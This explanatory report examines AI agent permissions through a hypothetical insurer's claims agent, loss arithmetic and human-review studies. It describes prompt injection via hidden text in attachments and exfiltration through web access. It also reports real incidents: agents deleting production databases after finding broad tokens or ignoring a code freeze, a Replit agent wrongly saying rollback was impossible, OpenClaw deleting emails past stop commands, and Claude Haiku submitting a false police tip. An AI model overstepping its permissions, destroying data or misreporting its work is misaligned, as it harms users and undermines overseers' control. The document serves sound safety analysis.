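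In October 2025 Meta published a design rule based on a similar idea, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers attacks meant to get the agent to delete a file or make a payment.

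An agent can satisfy the rule and still cause harm. The agents in the two institutes' tests leaked data when nobody was attacking them. An agent that can't send anything out can also give a biased answer. For example, a claimant could use hidden text in an attachment to instruct the insurer's agent to recommend full payment, and the only defence might be a handler who notices that the recommendation makes no sense.

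### Connecting the claims agent to medical records

Suppose the travel insurer keeps an archive of medical reports on 400,000 customers. Its policy excludes illnesses that a customer had but didn't declare, so the insurer connects the claims agent to the archive to check for them. The agent still only drafts decisions, and it can't change the records or contact anyone.

The agent already had two of Willison's capabilities, because it read claimants' private documents and any of those documents could contain planted instructions. The new connection gives the agent access to more private data, and how much more depends on how the insurer sets up the connection. The verdicts below are also interpretations.

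| Set-up | Records within reach during one claim | Who might see them | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate program checks the archive and gives the agent a yes or no | One fact about the claimant | The handler of that claim | Minor, if the handler can check the answer |
| Temporary access to the claimant's own file, with no persistent memory | One customer's file | The handler of that claim | Material, because drafts now depend on records that may be wrong |
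| Service account for the whole archive | 400,000 customers' files | Any handler who uses the agent | Material |
| Service account for the whole archive, plus web access | 400,000 customers' files | Anyone on the internet | Material, and contrary to the Rule of Two unless someone supervises the agent |

When the agent has temporary access to only one file, a claimant who plants an instruction in an attachment can reach only his own records, so theft is almost pointless. The same attachment could direct an agent using the service account to anyone's medical records.

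Web access might be requested separately months later, for example to let the agent look up flight delays. A reviewer who considers only that request will see a harmless tool for reading public information, but the tool also gives the agent a way to send data out, which it previously lacked. The reviewer therefore has to consider everything the agent can do after the change. The insurer should also check how handlers view the drafts. If their screens automatically load images from web addresses in a draft, there is already a way to send data out. Human review wouldn't prevent the theft, because the data could leave as soon as the handler opened the draft.

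Even without a leak, the connection could increase the insurer's losses. At baseline, the agent produces 200 wrong drafts a month, of which 40 take effect, causing a loss of $6,000. Suppose access to the medical records reduces these mistakes to 150 a month. But in 30 other claims a month, an error in the archive or a report about the wrong person leads the agent to wrongly recommend refusal. The handlers still catch 80% of the 150 old mistakes, but only 20% of the 30 new ones, because the recommendation matches the file. As a result, 30 + 24 = 54 errors take effect. If the mean loss stays at $150, the monthly loss rises to $8,100.

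As with the model swap, the agent does more harm even though its wrong drafts fall, from 200 to 180. A test that treated the archive as correct would count only 150 of the 180. To find the other 30, the insurer would have to compare some records with another source, such as the claimant's doctor. The $8,100 also leaves out the burden on the 24 claimants, who each now have to prove that an official medical record is wrong.

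### Whether read-only access is safe

There is a reasonable case for treating read-only access as safe. IMDA notes that an agent that can only read from a database cannot affect it, so the claims agent cannot alter the medical archive. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, is built on the same assumption. By default, it can read files without approval but needs approval to edit a file, run a command or make a network request. That is sensible for many coding projects, partly because requiring approval for network requests controls one way data could leave. Tencent still recommends stricter settings for projects that contain secrets or sensitive data.

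However, an agent can harm people by disclosing their records even if it leaves the database intact. An organisation can often restore a record from a backup after an agent changes it by mistake, but it can't make someone forget a diagnosis they have read. In the loss formula, a disclosure belongs to the irreversible share, so reading can do more permanent harm than some kinds of writing. Surapani and colleagues accept that a read often has milder consequences than a write, but argue that both need authorisation.

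The insurer could fairly call its first set-up safe, because the agent receives one fact about the claimant and the only person who sees it is already handling the claim. The service account is also "read-only", but a planted instruction could use it to reach 400,000 people's medical histories. An approval should therefore record which fields the agent can read, whose access rights it uses, what it keeps and how its output could leave the organisation. Without that record, a later reviewer deciding whether to let the agent send messages can't tell what it might send.

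## Permission to write, change and delete

When an agent can change records as well as read them, its mistakes stay in the database after the task ends. Write permission covers four kinds of action, which differ in how much an error destroys.

| Action | Example for the claims agent | Effect of an error | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending | Adds a note to a claim file | Adds something false but leaves the rest intact | Finding the entry and marking it as wrong |
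| Overwriting | Replaces a claimant's account number | Destroys the old value, unless the database keeps a history | The history, or a backup |
| Deleting | Removes a duplicate claim | Destroys the record, and sometimes others that depend on it | A backup, or a delay before the deletion takes effect |
| Changing permissions | Gives a temporary handler access to payments | Lets someone do further things | Withdrawing the permission and checking every action it allowed |

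Many databases let an administrator grant these powers separately. The fourth, editing access rights, can enlarge the other three because an agent that has it could give itself any permission it was not approved to have. A reviewer should therefore judge this power by the widest permission the agent could grant.

### Nominal and effective permission

An agent's nominal permission is what its job description and instructions allow. Its effective permission is every action that would succeed if the agent tried it. This depends on its tools, the logins behind them and any other credentials the agent can find, commonly access tokens, which are strings of characters that a program sends to prove it has permission. An agent with a command line can send requests to any online service it can reach, so if it finds a token with broad permissions, it can use all of them.

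ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT and personnel services, found such a gap in its own product during an internal security test in 2025, when its staff got an agent built for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay database. It wasn't supposed to use the function, but nothing stopped it when the testers worded their request the right way. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports this second-hand, from an Analytics India Magazine interview with Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer.

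That write function was the material permission. Cross doesn't say when the agent received it, whether anyone approved it or whether the test altered real salaries. An agent can gain such access unnoticed when it needs only one of a tool's several functions. Cross calls the result a permissions gap and not a model failure, but the model also followed a request that it should have refused. Removing the function is still a more reliable fix than expecting the model to refuse.

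The same mistake also does more harm in some databases than in others. In TechTarget's *ServiceNow AI push exposes different priorities in HR and IT* (2026), Lisa Highfield of the HR research firm McLean & Co. says that an IT agent's mistake leads to a follow-up ticket, while a serious HR mistake may break a rule or damage the relationship with an employee.

### Why errors in a record cost more

Suppose the travel insurer lets its claims agent enter bank details in the claims database, and 40 wrong account numbers a month get past the checks. The payment system uses each number for three later payments without checking it again, so the 40 errors lead to 120 wrong payments. If each wrong payment costs $150, the same as an average uncaught error at baseline, the monthly loss is $18,000 instead of $6,000. The mean loss per uncaught error has tripled to $450, even though the agent makes no more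 errors than before and the handlers catch no fewer.

If someone corrects an account number after the first payment, the other two payments go to the right account. An error in a record therefore does more harm the longer it stays there. The harm also depends on where the record has been copied. If the accounts department exports a list of payees every night, a correction in the claims database doesn't change the lists already exported.

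Some writes also can't be undone. To reverse a write, the insurer needs the old value and has to know which records changed. Even then, restoring the right account number doesn't bring back money that has gone to a stranger. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how the agent performs it. Until April 2026, customers of the cloud hosting company Railway who deleted a storage volume on its website had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions made through its API, the interface for other software, took effect at once.

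### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records, and it kept its database on Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published the next day. According to Crane, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, the one customers used. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation.

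Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he had no idea it could also delete volumes. He also says that every Railway token has full powers, which Railway disputes. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Crane's token covered his entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose.

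A token restricted to staging would have saved the database. But as Abdelwahab describes them, these narrower tokens are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there. PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

The material permission was the account-wide token. The agent acquired it once the token was in that file and the agent had access to the file, but neither account gives the date. Nobody reviewed this as a change to the agent, because PocketOS didn't know what the token could do. The agent was also subject to written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence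 of the cause, but the rules clearly didn't stop the request.

Railway restored PocketOS's data by Sunday, after early reports that months of it had been lost. Crane had written that the backups had disappeared too, because Railway stored them on the same volume, and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months, which matched what Crane could see on Saturday. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, but Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), for ABC News, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in contact.

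The deletion was therefore reversible, but the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. In the loss formula, this is a reversible error with a very high cost of reversing.

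### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent several days in July 2025 building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of company executives, according to *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. He asked on X how anyone could use the product for live work if it ignored orders and deleted databases.

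Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this "should never be possible". Replit then began to separate development and production databases automatically. Fortune (2025) reported that it also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk.

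The material permission was the development agent's write access to live data. This access came with the product, so there was no separate decision for Lemkin to review. During the code freeze, the agent was no longer allowed to write to the data, but it still had the access to do so.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier version. He tried anyway, and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. If he had believed the agent and started again, he would have permanently lost data that could be restored. After a deletion, people should check the backups themselves or ask the hosting company, since the agent may be wrong.

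### The Amazon outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* described an outage at Amazon Web Services two months earlier. Four unnamed people said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

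Amazon published a rebuttal blaming a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its length or mention a deletion. The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon said it didn't affect AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

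Amazon's and its employees' accounts of the permission are much closer. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally require it. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The material permission was therefore the engineer's own role, which Kiro could use. Neither Amazon nor the employees said when Amazon set up that role. Since it was broader than expected, any earlier review had missed how much it allowed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

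Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But the role may have been safer with a person, because few engineers would delete a live system to fix a fault. Huang points out that the engineers authorised Kiro to help with coding, but nobody authorised it to judge that deletion was the right fix. ServiceNow's Amanda Grady told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a fully autonomous agent needs its own identity and permissions.

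None of this shows that agents make such mistakes more often than people, and Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that they do. But Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference to AI was deleted before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. Even without comparative error rates, giving an engineer's role to an agent is a material change, because the organisation granted that role based on the engineer's judgement.

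### What limits the loss

A narrow token restricts where an agent can act, which records it can access and what it can do to them. For example, the insurer could give the claims agent a token that only lets it fill in empty account-number fields on open claims. The token should also expire quickly. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, stores no token on the user's machine and provides a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but ServiceNow's agent changed salaries with a function it already had.

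Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but it only helps if they notice before the delay ends. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The delay also applies only to deleting the volume itself, not to deleting data inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad describes accidentally deleting a group of tables within a live database. The customer had no backup of their own and had to ask Railway to look for an off-site copy.

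Backups need to be out of reach of any login that can delete the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a non-AI case in which Google Cloud deleted the data of a $124 billion fund. Keeping copies in several regions didn't prevent the loss, but the fund also had a backup with another company. The age of a backup matters too. If the insurer backs up its database every night, it could lose up to a day's work, or about 333 decisions, compared with about 30,000 if its latest backup is three months old.

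Backups work much better against deletions than against scattered wrong values. If the insurer restored the whole database to remove 40 wrong account numbers, it would also lose every correct entry made since the backup. It needs a record of each change and which person or agent made it. It also needs a way to spot the wrong numbers, such as a check that the name on the bank account matches the claimant's.

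Separate test and production systems would have prevented the Replit deletion. PocketOS had both, but the same token worked in each, so the separation didn't help. An agent that works on the test system should not be able to obtain a login for the live one.

### Drafts, logs and memory

Some writes leave the system of record unchanged, at least at first. Railway's website has a draft area that holds changes to a project until the user presses "deploy". The insurer could similarly let its agent put account numbers in a "pending" field, from which a handler copies them into the record. Adding this permission is usually not a material change, because the agent still only proposes. It becomes material if the agent can also approve its own entries, or if another program reads the pending field. For example, if the insurer's website uses pending entries to show customers the status of their claims,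 a draft refusal might appear there before a handler has checked it.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. A log of the agent's actions makes errors easier to trace, but the software around the agent should write it, because an agent's own reports can be false. Some payment ledgers are also append-only, and if a bank's software pays every new line, adding a line amounts to making a payment. An append-only log can also make a privacy error permanent. If the agent copies a diagnosis into a log that nobody can edit, the insurer can't simply remove it. Permission to append is therefore minor only if the entries contain nothing sensitive and no other process acts on them.

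Letting the claims agent keep notes between claims is a material change because an error in an agent's memory can affect every later task. Suppose the agent wrongly notes that the policy never covers mountain rescue, and the note affects 3% of claims. The agent will get 300 more drafts wrong each month, in addition to the 200 it gets wrong at baseline, without altering any record in the claims database. Memory that the insurer erases after each claim can't carry an error into later ones.

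Losing an instruction from memory can be just as harmful. Huang describes a Meta researcher who asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that last instruction. OpenClaw began deleting her messages in bulk and continued after she sent stop commands from her phone, until she shut it down manually. If the agent had only had permission to read her email, it could not have deleted the messages even after losing the instruction.

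## Permission to send, approve and pay

An organisation that keeps backups and logs can usually repair its own database after an agent's mistake, but it can't take back a letter that a customer has read or easily recover money from someone else's account. Permission to send, approve or pay can therefore be a material change even if the agent can't alter any records.

### From recommending to paying

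The claims agent could contribute to a decision in five ways, each of which leaves less for a handler to do:

- **Recommend.** The agent tells the handler that a claim looks valid, and the handler decides and writes the letter.
- **Draft.** The agent also writes the letter. Nothing takes effect until the handler uses it, but accepting a finished letter is easier than writing a different one.
- **Send.** The agent delivers the letter. The insurer can send a correction, but the claimant has already read the original, including any private data in it.
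- **Approve.** The agent accepts the claim on the insurer's behalf. This commits the insurer and can release other people's actions, for example if a clerk in the accounts department pays every approved claim.
- **Pay.** The agent moves the money.

At the approved baseline, the agent only writes drafts. The order "send, approve, pay" is only a rough guide to risk, since an agent that approves a $200,000 medical evacuation can do far more harm than one that pays $15 for a lost umbrella. One act can also include another. Sending an email with the words "we accept your claim" also approves the claim. If the accounts software automatically pays every approved claim, permission to approve is also permission to pay. A reviewer should work out what would happen after each act if nobody intervened.

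### When outsiders rely on a mistake

An insurer's claims agent could mistakenly email a foreign hospital that the insurer will cover a $30,000 operation on a traveller's broken hip, and the surgeon could operate that afternoon. Restoring the insurer's database to that morning's version would erase its record of the promise, but the hospital would still have the email and the bill.

The law often protects people who rely on such a promise. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an organisation is bound by what someone does on its behalf if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that this person had the power to do it. For example, if a shop's owner forbids the manager to place orders above $1,000, the owner may still have to pay for a $5,000 order from a supplier who didn't know about the ban and had good reason to think the manager could place larger orders.

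Courts developed this doctrine for human representatives, and it is less clear how it applies to software, which isn't a legal person. But a company can also be liable for its software's statements on other grounds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but Air Canada didn't grant it after travel, as another page on its website explained. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

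The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on the answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The two grounds can lead to very different sums. Suppose the claims agent wrongly accepts an $8,000 claim, and the claimant then spends $500 on a treatment they would otherwise have skipped. The insurer may owe the full $8,000 if the acceptance is binding, but only the $500 if it is liable just for a careless statement.

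Air Canada's chatbot caused this loss without the power to approve anything, because its answers went straight to customers. Apparent authority also depends on what the organisation shows outsiders, so an agent's role can grow even if its tools stay the same. If the insurer lets the agent write from the official claims address under a manager's name, claimants have more reason to treat its messages as final. A notice that only a handler can accept a claim would reduce this risk. It should appear in the message itself, since Air Canada was held liable even though the correct policy was elsewhere on its website.

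### The false homicide tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, it was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

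The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive". But they did not rule out submitting forms, as Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A law professor argues in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* that the model treated anything not on the list of forbidden actions as acceptable. The ban on destructive submissions could have covered an invented witness statement, but only if the model classified it as destructive. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because it would have forbidden anything its author forgot to include.

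The false homicide tip did little damage. The police site's records showed it marked as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic couldn't have relied on that safeguard, because it belonged to the police and officials didn't explain why the tip went to spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police hadn't known about it and called the delay "unacceptable". An outsider who receives a false message may have no reason to doubt it, so the sender has to find the mistake and tell them.

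Anthropic disclosed the incident, along with several others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). One of the report's four categories is submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic considers the incidents much less severe than its models' earlier security breaches and says they had "minimal real-world impact". The incidents included 20 visa applications submitted through the US State Department's website, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. The applications were incomplete, and the department never processed them.

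In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. On someone else's website, the owner decides which button sends the form, and which one it is may not be clear until the agent has clicked it. Permission to fill in forms on live websites is therefore close to permission to send them.

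Anthropic has since extended its restrictions on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. IMDA likewise recommends that organisations using OpenClaw enforce human approval through the surrounding system rather than written instructions where possible. Trump administration officials also responded, saying that AI companies must now notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*.

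### Separation of duties

Organisations commonly require at least two people to make a payment, so that whoever proposes it can't also approve it. Accountants call this separation of duties. It means that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and that a second person has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

Approval provides much less protection when an agent approves its own proposals. If the agent misreads the policy's exclusion for ski injuries when it proposes a payment, it may well make the same mistake when it approves the payment. It could also accept a forged hospital invoice both times. The insurer's records would show two completed steps, which could give an auditor false confidence.

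Splitting the work between two agents doesn't stop either one from completing a payment alone if both use the same login. The payment system can't tell them apart, so it can't enforce a rule that a different agent must approve. An attacker who took control of one agent could also complete the whole payment. Afterwards, the payment log wouldn't show which agent approved it.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether they may do it. They argue that a system should check authorisation every time an agent uses a tool, including when it sends a message or starts a transaction. A shared login doesn't even identify the agent, so the insurer would need to give each agent its own login and have the payment system reject any approval from the account that proposed the payment. Two agents that run on the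 same model may still make the same mistake, so a second agent isn't automatically a substitute for a human checker.

An agent can also acquire conflicting duties through separate requests, just as web access became dangerous once the claims agent could read the medical archive. If the insurer lets the agent correct customers' bank details in March and make small payments in June, then from June it can send money to any account it enters.

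The timing of the second check matters too. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold. IMDA presents this as a conflict between agents with different goals. It could also be a useful separation of duties, but only if the check comes before the customer sees the offer. After that, blocking the refund would break the company's promise to the customer.

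Checking an agent's payments doesn't catch every costly promise it makes. Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs use an agent called Claudius to run vending machines in Anthropic's offices. People review its purchase requests, but it also negotiates prices with customers. One employee tricked it out of $200 by claiming it had already promised a discount, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. The legal doctrine of apparent authority wouldn't protect a customer who invented the promise, but Claudius had still lost the money. Anthropic and Andon Labs later added an AI "chief executive" that negotiates prices with Claudius before Claudius makes an offer.

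### Mandates and spending limits

When an agent shops for someone, the seller and the bank need evidence of what that person authorised. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in September 2025, is one of the new technical standards meant to provide it. Under the protocol, the seller receives a payment token instead of the customer's card number. The token works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time.

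Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, records the customer's permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. A customer who is present signs for the exact items and price. To have the agent buy something later, the customer signs conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The agent can then complete a purchase that meets those conditions without asking again.

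A signed mandate makes later disputes easier to settle, because nobody can alter it without invalidating the signature. But it protects the customer only against mistakes its conditions cover. A mandate that allows any flight to Rome under $400, for example, also allows a $390 ticket for the wrong week. A limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total unless the scheme restricts the number of purchases or keeps a running sum.

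The insurer could adapt these ideas to the payments it makes to claimants. For each claim, the payment system could give the agent a single-use permission, expiring at the end of the day, to pay the claimant's verified account up to the amount a handler has approved. This would prevent the agent from paying someone else or paying too much, but it could still pay an invalid claim that the handler had approved.

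### Immediate sending and payment

At the approved baseline, assume that letters and payments leave the insurer a day or more after the handler's decision. Staff can withdraw many mistaken decisions in that time for the price of reopening a file. Now the insurer lets the agent send the letter and the money as soon as the handler accepts a draft. As before, 40 errors a month take effect, but the reversible share drops from 90% to 50%:

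mean loss = 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $1,320 = $670

The expected monthly loss rises from $6,000 to 40 × $670 = $26,800, although the agent makes no more mistakes than before. Irreversible errors rise from 4 to 20. To bring the loss back to $6,000 through better checking alone, the handlers would have to catch about 95.5% of errors instead of 80%.

This calculation assumes that the 16 newly irreversible errors cost as much per error as the original 4. That may be too pessimistic, since some would be small overpayments or confusing letters. If they cost $300 each, the total would be $10,480, still 75% above the baseline. Fast payment also helps a claimant with a hospital bill due. The insurer could keep much of that benefit by sending money immediately only when the amount is small and the account details haven't changed recently.

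### Small limits, internal messages and delayed sending

A low approval limit can limit losses from the agent's errors, but the insurer also needs a cap for each customer and for each day. Suppose 2,000 of the monthly claims are for $50 or less, and the insurer lets the agent approve these without a handler but not refuse them. At a 2% error rate, the agent would wrongly approve at most 40 claims, costing the insurer no more than $2,000. But without the caps, a customer who discovers the limit could split a $900 bill into 18 claims of $50.

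A small approval can have larger consequences too. If the agent reimburses a $40 taxi ride to a hospital, the claimant may conclude that the insurer has agreed to cover the illness and book expensive treatment. The $50 permission is material because it removes the handler's check. The review can still be fairly short if the payment system enforces the caps and each letter makes clear that the approval covers only that expense.

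Messages to colleagues are usually safer, since the insurer can reach everyone who received one and correct it before an outsider relies on it. Letting the agent tell handlers that a file is incomplete would normally be a minor change. But if the accounts department treats a message that a claim is "cleared for payment" as an instruction to pay, an agent that can send it has the power to approve payments. The insurer also has to check the mailing list, which may include outside contractors, or staff who have no right to see medical details.

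A delayed-send queue holds each message for a fixed time so that someone can stop it. The AI agent Claudius closed its vending business after ten days without a sale, then noticed that it was still being charged a $2 fee. It wrote an email to the FBI reporting a financial crime. The message never went out because the team monitors all outgoing communication, according to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*.

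If nobody checks a queue in time, it only postpones the action, like Railway's delay on deletions. It can still limit the effect of a systematic fault. If the claims agent uses outdated policy wording for three days before anyone notices, a one-day queue would hold back about 333 of the 1,000 affected letters, but the rest would already have gone. A one-day queue that nobody read wouldn't have stopped the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic took 72 days to find. Adding permission to send is therefore still a material change even with such a queue, unless a person has to release each message.

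## Removal of human review

At the approved baseline, the travel insurer's handlers check every draft the claims agent produces. If the insurer ends those checks, the agent keeps the same model, data and tools, but all its mistakes take effect. The harm this does depends on how many mistakes the handlers were catching, which few organisations measure.

### Degrees of removal

An organisation can reduce human review in steps. Staff might check every action before it takes effect, or only exceptions, which are actions that meet some rule, such as a payment above $5,000. They might instead check a sample of finished actions, or none. The table applies these arrangements to the agent's 10,000 claims a month, of which it gets 200 wrong.

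| Arrangement | Assumption | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft | Handlers catch 80% of errors | 40 |
| Exceptions only | The rule selects 120 of the 200 wrong drafts, and handlers catch 80% of those | 104 |
| A 5% sample afterwards | Handlers recognise 80% of the errors in the sample | 200, of which they later find 8 |
| No review | None needed | 200 |
| Every draft, in name only | Handlers approve everything | 200 |

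Reviewing exceptions works only as well as the rule that selects them. If the agent itself decides which drafts are doubtful, it won't flag a mistake it is confident about.

Sampling decisions afterwards has a catch rate of zero, because the catch rate includes only errors stopped before they take effect. Sampling is much better at finding systematic faults. A 5% sample is about 17 decisions a day. If a fault spoils 3% of decisions, handlers who recognise 80% of the spoiled ones will find the first after about two and a half days on average. By then the agent will have spoiled about 25 decisions. Without the sample, the insurer might not learn of the fault until customers complained.

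Checking an agent's work afterwards also depends on a complete record. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks imagines an agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes along the way. The logs don't show those changes, so the person who reads them in the morning assumes all is well. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people need to set agents' constraints beforehand, monitor them as they work and audit them afterwards, and that each practice has its own limits.

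In the table's last row, human review has been removed in practice, because the handlers still click "approve" but no longer read the drafts. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it properly, or through approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the number of requests grows. The insurer's records look the same as before, and no one has asked for permission to change anything.

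### Why the catch rate decides

With review, the number of errors that take effect is actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate). Without review, it is actions × error rate. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the effect of removing review:

increase in uncaught errors = 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate)

If an agent makes 200 errors a month and the handlers who review its work catch 80% of them, removing review multiplies the uncaught errors by 5, from 40 to 200. If the mean loss stays at $150 per uncaught error, the monthly loss rises from $6,000 to $30,000. If the handlers catch only 10% of the errors, 180 already get through, so removing review multiplies the uncaught errors by only 1.11.

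Removing review can multiply losses by more than it multiplies errors. Suppose 40 of the agent's 200 errors would be irreversible. The handlers, who take particular care with those, catch 36 of the 40 and 124 of the other 160, which is still 80% overall. Without their review, the insurer bears 40 irreversible errors at $1,320 each and 160 reversible ones at $20 each, for a monthly loss of $56,000, more than nine times the baseline. An organisation should therefore estimate a separate catch rate for its most expensive errors.

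Under this formula, the worse the reviewers are, the easier it is to justify removing them. If the insurer discovers that its handlers catch only 10% of errors, it can correctly say that ending review would add just 20 errors a month. But it approved the agent on the assumption that 40 errors a month would take effect, and the real number is 180. The earlier approval therefore no longer covers the agent, whether or not the insurer ends review.

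### What reviewers catch

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a separate model, rather than the user, checks potentially risky actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

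If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, removing review would increase uncaught errors by only 16%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer responsible for a company's live database might read more carefully.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, such as answering invitations and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what they had asked for, including reading their bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Most of them approved one of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a real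 traveller might welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Yan's requests described each action in plain words, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The claims handlers' work is more like the second experiment, since they read drafts all day and only one in 50 is wrong. An insurer that assumes a catch rate of 80% without measuring it may be badly mistaken.

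Asking people less often didn't make them stricter. In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group asked about every action. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and the group blocked only about 40% in total. Partway through, Yan began assigning new recruits only to this group, which makes its result a little less reliable. A person had approved about 90% of the overreach that went ahead in this group, so an auditor who saw only the log might conclude that review had worked.

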